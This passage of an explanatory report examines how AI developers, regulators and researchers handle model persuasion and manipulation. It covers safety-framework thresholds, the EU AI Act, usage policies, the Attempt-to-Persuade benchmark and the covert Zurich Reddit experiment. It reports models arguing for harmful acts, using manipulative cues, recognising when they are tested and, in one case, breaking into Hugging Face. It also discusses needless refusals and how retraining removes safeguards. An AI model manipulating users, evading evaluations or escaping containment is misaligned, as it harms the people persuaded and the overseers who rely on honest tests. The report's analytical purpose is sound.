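Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company published the framework's first version in May 2024 and the latest, which keeps the threshold, in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines thresholds called *critical capability levels*. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

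The threshold covers misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate people, so a companion chatbot that learned by itself to keep lonely users from leaving would not obviously count. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes the threshold as applying to direct interactions between people and AI, which seems to exclude a propagandist who publishes model-written posts elsewhere. The April 2026 version introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, although manipulation doesn't have one yet. The company calls the area exploratory and says it may change the threshold substantially.

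The threshold also concerns outcome harm, not process harm. Google DeepMind says this is because the framework is about capabilities, so it covers the damage a model could do if it succeeded. A model that constantly tries to manipulate people but never changes their minds would stay below the threshold.

#### Alert thresholds

Developers test a model only now and then, so it could pass a critical level between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets a lower *alert threshold* for each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. The response is usually to add safeguards, but if the model is far from dangerous, the company may raise the alert threshold instead.

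Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how this worked for hacking. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then looked at 13 more realistic challenges, each requiring an attack from start to finish. The model solved none of them, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level, but kept its safeguards in place.

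It is difficult to imagine an equivalent test for manipulation. Researchers can build a fake company network for a model to attack, but not a fake electorate for it to manipulate, and the simulated people they have tried so far don't change their minds the way real people do.

#### What other companies' models can do

If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind could still release it after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. In deciding what is acceptable, the company may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

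The reasoning is sound for a single release, because a fraudster who can already use one highly persuasive model gains little from a second. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for the rest. The clause could also matter from the start, because models from several companies have already proved more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

OpenAI has a similar clause for the risks it tracks, with stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards only if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't attach those conditions to its clause, though the company stresses that some safeguards help society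 only if the whole industry adopts them.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to agree on more of the facts than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind includes persuasion in its framework but recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a highly manipulative model. It concluded that very expensive security wasn't justified, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't belong in its framework, but its fifth test and its remark about societal solutions rest on much the same view of the harm.

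### Was Gemini 3 Pro below the line?

In November 2025, Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level. It relied mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK, similar to the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues. In DeepMind's experiment, 421 participants talked to a model that could use manipulative techniques, and the other 189 read cards instead.

On most measures, talking to Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than reading the cards did. But the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant. The company says the results did not come near the alert threshold.

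Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help someone reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, so it mattered little in judging whether the model had reached the threshold. The company said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look for ways to reduce it.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, object to the conclusion about effectiveness. They published their analysis through FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They point out that the odds of belief change were, on average, about twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the error bars, which show the range of values consistent with the data, covered almost the whole chart. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that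 Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive and the experiment had too few people to prove it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 18 of 60 people change sides after talking to an old model, and 27 of 60 others do after talking to a new one. The share rises from 30% to 45%, and the odds nearly double. The margin of error on that 15-point rise is about 17 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 32. A researcher could truthfully report no significant difference between the models, but that result wouldn't show that they were equally persuasive.

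The objection seems right, though limited. Doubled odds are a reason to collect more data, especially when the same model has become more likely to manipulate people. The later study with 10,101 people doesn't settle the matter, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards, not with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But Gemini 3 Pro could be twice as persuasive as its predecessor and still be far from causing severe harm, because the critical level isn't defined by improvement over the previous model. It matters more whether the top of those wide error bars was also below the alert threshold, because Google DeepMind's policy is to treat a model as possibly dangerous if the evidence can't rule out that it has reached a critical level. The company's report gives no figure for the manipulation alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the results were.

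The company also cited outside testers, who sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Kowal and colleagues, however, found in their own test that the model would argue for almost any harmful claim. These findings disagree about how readily the model refuses harmful requests, which is a separate question from how persuasive it is.

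### What European law requires

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, both in force since February 2025, cover manipulation without setting any level of ability. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if several further conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
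- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The distortion can be the system's aim or only its effect. A chatbot that frightens a pensioner into sending his savings to a stranger by inventing a banking crisis would probably meet every condition. The bookshop chatbot that secretly favoured sponsored titles would not meet the last condition, because buying the wrong novel does not cause significant harm.

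Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation so as to materially distort their behaviour, even without a manipulative or deceptive technique. The ban again applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The lender that offers an expensive funeral loan to a grieving woman could break this rule because she is short of money. Her grief alone might not be enough, since bereavement isn't on the list.

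The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act depend on how seriously a system harms people, not on how persuasive it is, so they cover a mediocre chatbot that ruins one pensioner but probably not a superhuman persuader that costs each customer a few euros. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause across society. Developers can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

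The Code led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal obligations in Europe and California, covers all four risks. The severe risks it describes include the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets. Persuasion could meet that bar more easily, but the "single incident" wording fits a chemical attack better than harm that builds up over a year of slanted advice.

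OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may be better than evaluating models beforehand. Even its definition focuses on use, giving influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI has therefore accepted the legal category but hasn't changed its view of how to deal with it.

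### Where the frameworks stand now

OpenAI plans to change the Preparedness Framework again. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had decided to rewrite the framework after two events that had little to do with persuasion. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

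The episode does show that a threshold can change how a company trains its models. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking under the existing framework. Under that framework, no result on a persuasion test could trigger a similar response.

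OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has held back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also describes sealed computing environments that keep models in training off the internet. These can contain a model that tries to break out, but they don't address persuasion, which happens in ordinary conversations with people who have chosen to talk to the model.

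Other developers have taken different positions. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. xAI's framework of August 2025 instead set a loose limit on a model's propensity to lie. The company would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

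Longer safety reports haven't necessarily made these decisions easier to check. The report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google released in autumn 2026, has 217 pages, but thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it often gives scores without any way to tell what they mean. thezvi also says that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested. If so, counts of manipulative cues will be harder to trust, since a model that suspects a test could behave better than usual.

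### A property of the model or a matter of use?

Critics of OpenAI's decision worry mostly about timing. thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many of the problems that persuasive AI causes, and that other teams at OpenAI could handle the milder ones. But even with advance warning, no society could cope with a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. By the time investigators notice such a model's effects, the people who could have stopped it may already trust it, so a developer should track the ability long before it becomes dangerous.

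That argument depends on the extreme levels being possible. Persuasion may have a ceiling, because people can stop reading, ask a friend or refuse to change their minds. The AI's advantage over the debaters came from writing more and faster, and people can't read much faster than they already do. But a ceiling on persuasion in short chats between strangers might not apply to an assistant that someone has trusted for years, and measuring the ability regularly would be an easy way to find out.

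OpenAI's defenders can point to evidence from outside experiments that harm from persuasion depends heavily on the audience, which a test before release can't measure. Kalla's covert and open tests gave very different results, so the same model could look harmless or dangerous depending on which test someone used. Monitoring customers can also expose an influence operation no matter how persuasive the model is.

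A developer also can't tell from a high score what to fix. With biological weapons, a developer can refuse a narrow set of laboratory questions and leave most biologists unaffected. But refusing a similarly narrow set of questions would not remove most of a model's power to persuade.

The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because a company doesn't have to weaken a model that reaches a threshold. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the safeguards the company might apply include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks. OpenAI already uses several of these against influence operations. But Google DeepMind's threshold also requires the company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it releases the model. OpenAI can start monitoring on the day of release and improve it as investigators learn, without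 having to show in advance that it will be enough.

The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can then no longer see what people do with the model or close their accounts, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release, when it can assess the model's abilities. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this, but the company may still publish the weights of a model above the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

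Neither company's approach does much about a developer that uses its own assistant to influence the public. OpenAI investigates the people who use its products. Google DeepMind's framework considers misuse by employees and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. These measures might stop a rogue engineer, but not a decision by the company's leaders. Article 5 would apply to such a decision too, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, which would be difficult if the assistant had moved each user's opinion by a single point.

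## Which requests for persuasion do models refuse, and what do refusals cost?

Developers also limit persuasion by setting usage policies for customers and by training models to decline some requests. The two limits often don't match. A usage policy can forbid a campaign from publishing letters from invented voters, but a model asked for one such letter can't check whether the voter exists. A model may also decline work that the policy allows.

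### The published rules

OpenAI has stricter rules on politics than Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people, exploiting their vulnerabilities or impersonating anyone. They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning more narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns can use ChatGPT to summarise polls or plan events, but not to write bulk emails, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or decide which voter should get which message. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

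Anthropic once had a similar ban and has loosened it twice. Its June 2024 policy forbade lobbying and campaigning, including asking for votes or donations. In August 2025, the company announced narrower rules because users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules still forbade using Claude to target voters.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has no general ban on targeting voters either. According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), the old ban could have blocked harmless work, such as translating voter guides or sending "ballot cure" notices, which tell people how to fix a mistake on a postal ballot. The new policy still forbids deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data (Business Today, *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on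 model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, 2026). It took effect nine days after the US midterms, so the old ban applied during the campaign.

Most of Anthropic's remaining rules on influence prohibit concealment. Customers may not create fake personas or news outlets, hide who is sponsoring a message meant to sway public opinion, or send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. They also may not plant material that misrepresents its source where search engines and chatbots will find it. That last rule would prohibit a network of fake local newspapers but not the honest Ballotpedia profiles that the candidate near Denver arranged.

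Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter, and has no rule on campaigning or voter targeting. It forbids scams and other deceptive actions. It also forbids three things only when the aim is to deceive: impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes, and claims that a person alone created AI-generated content. Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

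Meta has published less about its language models. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the policy for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, forbids creating or promoting disinformation. But Meta's election statement has no information about safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI assistant. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI, the developer of Grok.

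Anthropic forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has similar wording but also requires significant harm. A bookshop whose chatbot secretly pushed sponsored titles might therefore comply with Article 5 and still break Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's policy forbids manipulation without defining it, so customers have to guess whether guilt trips and flattery count.

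Both companies also have documents about how their models should behave, which matter most when the model itself might do the persuading. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a commitment to keep ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts to nudge them in one direction, but users can still ask it for a one-sided speech. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) cites the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The principle comes from Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. These documents are among the few published limits on a developer that might want to influence its own users, but the developer can rewrite them.

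### One campaign, six requests

Suppose a candidate for mayor promises to keep the town's hospital open, and her campaign asks a model for help with six tasks. In this table, "allowed" means only that the company's published rules don't seem to forbid the task.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a leaflet | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft an honest speech | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
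| Write versions of the leaflet for five voter groups | Forbidden | Allowed since 12 November | Allowed |
| Play on one group's fears in a leaflet | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed if accurate |
| Pose as local residents | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Run fifty accounts | Forbidden if automated | Forbidden if they hide who runs them | Forbidden if they deceive people |

OpenAI's rules are unclear on whether a campaign may use its models to produce a Polish version of a leaflet for 20,000 homes. OpenAI lists translation among the tasks that campaigns may do, but on its help page it forbids workflows that create or adapt campaign messages at scale.

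OpenAI's rule depends on who delivers the words. ChatGPT may help draft a speech in which the candidate promises to save the hospital, but may not turn the same promise into an email to 20,000 voters. It also seems to be allowed to draft five speeches for five audiences if she gives each one herself, but it may not write five versions of a leaflet, even if a person checks every version before it goes out.

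The leaflet that plays on fear might tell older voters that closing the hospital would lengthen the average ambulance journey from 10 minutes to 40. OpenAI forbids the leaflet because it is aimed at one segment of voters, whether or not the figures are right. Anthropic bans misleading information about policies, which would cover the leaflet if the figures were wrong. If they are accurate, only its rule on manipulative techniques could apply, and that rule refers to products and services, which may not include a leaflet. An accurate leaflet also wouldn't be manipulation on most of the philosophical accounts, because voters would have good reason to be afraid.

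Requests to pose as residents are the clearest case for refusal. OpenAI lists fake voter letters among its examples of forbidden uses, and Anthropic lists *astroturfing*, which means making an organised campaign look like a spontaneous movement. Google forbids impersonating "an individual". That may not cover an invented neighbour, but Google's rule against deceptive actions should.

The fifty accounts would break all three policies if they pretended to belong to fifty residents. If each is openly labelled as the campaign's page for a particular neighbourhood, Anthropic and Google seem to allow them unless they send spam. OpenAI would still forbid the campaign to generate their posts in bulk or automate them.

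A model would need much more information than it has to apply this table. A real resident worried about the hospital might ask for the same letter that the campaign wants to fake. A student might ask for five versions of a leaflet as coursework. Models can refuse when a customer states a forbidden purpose, but a customer who knows the rules has no reason to state it.

Early versions of ChatGPT often complied even when the purpose was obvious. A Washington Post investigation before the 2024 US election found that users could easily get ChatGPT to write campaign messages that OpenAI's rules forbade, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation made personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription.

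### Requests to argue for extreme claims

Most of the hospital campaign's requests are lawful, and reasonable people disagree about whether a model should help with them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade benchmark to test whether models refuse indefensible requests. Leading models almost always refused to help a user commit a serious crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one.

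The benchmark has 600 topics, divided equally among six categories:

- harmless facts
- harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie
- controversial social and political questions
- conspiracy theories
- claims that would weaken human control over AI
- plainly harmful acts, including murder, torture, human trafficking and the sexual abuse of children

For each topic, the test has four steps:

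1. GPT-4o plays a person whose belief in the claim is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale.
2. The researchers instruct the model they are testing to persuade that person.
3. The two models talk for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, decides whether each message from the tested model was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for refusals.

The test counts attempts to persuade, so it matters less that simulated people change their minds differently from real ones. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about plainly harmful acts. It could usually tell whether a message attempted persuasion but was poor at judging how strong the attempt was, so the test counts a weak argument for a crime the same as a strong one.

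The 2025 paper tested ten models. All of them argued for the harmless claims every time, and most also argued for nearly all of the controversial claims and conspiracy theories. Only the Claude models refused any of the controversial topics. When the topic was a plainly harmful act, Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in about 30% of cases and GPT-4o in more than half. The small downloadable model Llama 3.1 8B was among the most cautious and refused nearly every request about violence, trafficking or torture. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor complied. It might reply, for example, that police study such methods to stop them.

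In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people to commit plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost every case, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more neutral instruction lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate only to 75%.

Google's models varied in ways that suggest nobody was controlling for this behaviour. The rate rose and fell sharply between successive releases of Gemini Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one. More reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which were already near zero. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, did better than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generation the smaller model had done worse.

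The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a developer can nearly eliminate this kind of persuasion without making a model refuse persuasion in general. Those two models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or against human control of AI. In different tests of later models, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game that required it to trick another model, and GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories when researchers told it to promote them.

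### What refusals cost

A model that refused to discuss conspiracy theories would also refuse to talk people out of them. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a language model could durably reduce people's belief in such theories. Kowal and colleagues cite that work, along with studies in which models increased people's intention to get vaccinated and their concern about climate change. Refusing all persuasion on these topics would lose these benefits. A developer could keep them by having the model refuse only requests to argue for a particular side, but would then have to decide which side is right.

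That is easy enough for the moon landing. GPT-5.2's tendency to argue the other side did more good than a refusal would have, because it weakened belief in the theories. The same tendency would be a serious fault on immigration, because a user who asked for a speech in favour of open borders could get one opposing open borders.

Developers can measure needless refusals by testing legitimate requests alongside harmful ones. In April 2026, Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful election requests, such as for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. A model that refused everything would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. But Anthropic wrote the test to fit its own policy, so we can't use the scores to judge whether the policy restricts the right requests. On a similar test based on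 OpenAI's rules, a model could score 100% while refusing to write an honest email for a candidate.

Refusals can also favour one side. A model that writes a speech for higher taxes but declines to write one for lower taxes is biased, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself. Anthropic tests for this with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

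Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both mark a model down for declining to discuss certain political topics, and he doubts that declining is a sign of bias. He is right if the model declines for everyone. A model that refuses to write a speech on tax for either side is unhelpful but fair. But equal rules can still produce unequal numbers of refusals. If one party's supporters ask for more false claims than the other's, an accurate model will refuse them more often, and they will probably call it biased.

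A rule that treats every party alike may also affect some more than others. A national party can pay copywriters and translators to produce five versions of a leaflet in three languages. A first-time candidate for a town council may have only her evenings and a ChatGPT subscription, so OpenAI's ban restricts her far more. This unequal effect is probably the strongest objection to banning the use of AI for honest campaign messages, and it gets stronger as AI becomes a normal part of office work.

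Such a ban also restricts speech that is lawful and ordinary in a democracy. OpenAI applies its campaign rules to everyone, so a tenants' group could not use ChatGPT to write a brief on rent control for mass distribution before a referendum. The ban on lobbying seems to stop a cancer charity from getting help to ask legislators for a higher tobacco tax. Both groups can still speak by writing their own text or using another company's model. But if every major developer adopted OpenAI's rules, a few companies would decide how campaigns may use a common writing tool, without any legislature voting on it.

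OpenAI can reply that its rule is politically neutral and relatively simple to apply. It can enforce a ban on bulk campaign messages without judging whether a message about the hospital is true or exploits anyone's fears. Anthropic has to make those judgements, and will sometimes get them wrong in the middle of an election. A temporary ban might also be a sensible precaution while researchers learn what campaign chatbots can do.

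The evidence so far only weakly supports that precaution, since tailoring makes messages only slightly more persuasive and few voters have been willing to talk to campaign chatbots. The better reason to worry about five versions of a leaflet is that they might make incompatible promises. A rule on openness could address that without restricting the translations.

### Models that anyone can retrain

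All these refusals depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Kowal and colleagues showed that retraining may remove most of them, even in GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Retraining cut its refusal rate on plainly harmful topics from between 10% and 40%, depending on the topic, to 3% or less. When users download a model and retrain it themselves, no company can even check the training data. The refusals of Llama 3.1 8B therefore offer little protection against users who modify it.

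Retraining requires some skill and suitable hardware, which will deter some people. A propagandist who has both loses little by using a free model, because training can also make a small model more persuasive, and an influence operation may need only fluent text in the right language. Refusals by the leading commercial models probably hinder a well-funded state less than they hinder an angry individual who wants fifty abusive letters quickly.

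Refusals also protect the person in the conversation. Someone who talks to a mainstream assistant every day is safer if it won't argue for violence, even if other models would. People who misuse AI don't always switch to another model when one refuses. After ChatGPT declined to plan a smear campaign, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement returned to it with other tasks.

### What account monitoring adds

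In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding a network of about 70 websites that looked like independent local news outlets but were all linked to an advertising agency in France. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* reports that the network used Claude to write articles in a fixed format, each with three or four internal links. It published at least 8,913 of them in around 20 languages, though most attracted few readers. A model would have had little reason to refuse to write any one of those articles. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organisation.

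Monitoring also gives developers another chance to stop misuse when refusals fail. Anthropic simulated longer conversations in which someone builds up an influence operation step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 94%, without the extra monitoring that the models have in public use. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, but 20 similar attempts from one account should be easier to notice than one.

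Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. With the safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The difference is a rough measure of what refusals prevent, and of the protection that would be lost if comparable models became available without them.

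Outsiders can't easily tell how well monitoring works. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but that total covers violations of every kind and doesn't show how many the company missed. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Bernard notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaigns that used the company's own generative AI. There may have been none, or Google may have missed them or chosen not to report them there.

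Monitoring for covert campaigns means examining the political writing of people who aren't running one. It also requires trust in how the developer grants exceptions. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and the clause that permits this doesn't exclude the rules on influence operations. If the hospital campaign instead runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer will see its requests, and only the platforms where it posts could notice the fifty accounts.

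## Where does persuasion research end and an influence operation begin?

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran something similar to the invented hospital campaign. It used accounts that posted AI-written comments to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Nobody on the forum knew. The team was trying to measure persuasion, but a platform investigator who found the accounts would have had good reason to suspect a covert campaign.

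### The Zurich experiment

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it produced its comments:

1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post. In the *personalised* condition, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the *community-aligned* condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
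3. The system drafted 16 replies, and a model acting as judge chose one in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. The accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

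| Condition | Share of comments that earned a delta | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The first two rows are almost the same, so the team gained little or nothing from profiling people based on their histories, which was the most intrusive part of the experiment. That fits the laboratory evidence on tailoring.

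The gap between the AI and the human replies is harder to interpret. The 3% for humans counts every direct reply, including careless ones. The team also compared its accounts with forum members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the generic comments still did better than about 96% of them. But the team left out 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered because they had since been deleted. More seriously, none of the three conditions separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of the false identities. Someone who gives a delta to an abuse counsellor may be trusting the counsellor's experience, which an openly artificial account couldn't claim to have.

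### What the university, the moderators and Reddit did

The project went to a university ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four planned studies, and was the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The team then broke the forum's rule against AI comments and told participants nothing until the experiment was over. The team nevertheless wrote in its summary that the committee had approved the study.

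The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment.

When they had finished, the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators and offered to debrief its members. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told members about the research themselves on 26 April 2025.

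They had also complained to the university, which replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning but would not block publication. It said that the project had yielded "important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal.

Reddit was less forgiving, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company banned the accounts and worked with the moderators to remove the comments. Within days the researchers had apologised and decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The researchers have stayed anonymous, and one told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

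Anyone can still read how the system worked, although the team gave up publication and the findings never went through a journal's review. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the summary after the team withdrew it, and Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments.

### Was the secrecy necessary?

The researchers had a serious defence. Members of r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, so the accounts gave people what they had asked for. Real propagandists hide what they are doing, so only a test on an unaware audience can show how persuasive they would be. The team reported that no member suggested AI had written the accounts' comments, which is useful for a platform to know. The team admitted breaking the rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

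There is some evidence that people are harder to persuade when they know about the attempt. In the British experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, revealing a chatbot's goal and instructions seemed to weaken its effect on all 60 policy issues. But less detailed warnings may change little. In one condition of *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their conspiracy theory was untrue didn't detectably weaken the effect.

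Researchers can also keep a secret from people who have agreed to be in a study. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot used participants' heart rate and pupil data to adapt its arguments. Each participant had two conversations before learning that the chatbot could do this, and two afterwards. The approved protocol limited the deception to the first two conversations, restricted the topics to everyday opinions, let people stop at any time and ended with a full debriefing. Kalla's eight-week experiment also measured covert persuasion by giving people a chatbot to use, without sending fake members into a forum.

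None of these designs reproduces a forum whose members don't know they are being studied. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators for permission, though the moderators might well have refused. But the moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. They also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members.

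The damage also went beyond convincing anyone of a bad argument, because the members had asked to hear from people. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether they would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' right to study technology companies, says the experiment also wronged the groups whose members the bots impersonated. A real assault survivor who tells her story on the forum now has to expect some readers to think she is a chatbot.

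The defence shows that the question was worth asking, but not that the team had to invent a rape victim to answer it, especially since the study's design couldn't measure what the invention contributed.

### Tests for telling them apart

People who judge such cases tend to ask about consent, disclosure, review, the topic, the number of people exposed, correction and who gains. The table applies these criteria to five kinds of work. The campaign in the table texts voters under its own name and tests which messages do best.

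| Test | Consented laboratory study | Covert study on consenting people | Zurich experiment | Campaign's message testing | State-run operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people agree to take part? | Yes | Yes, without knowing everything | No | No | No |
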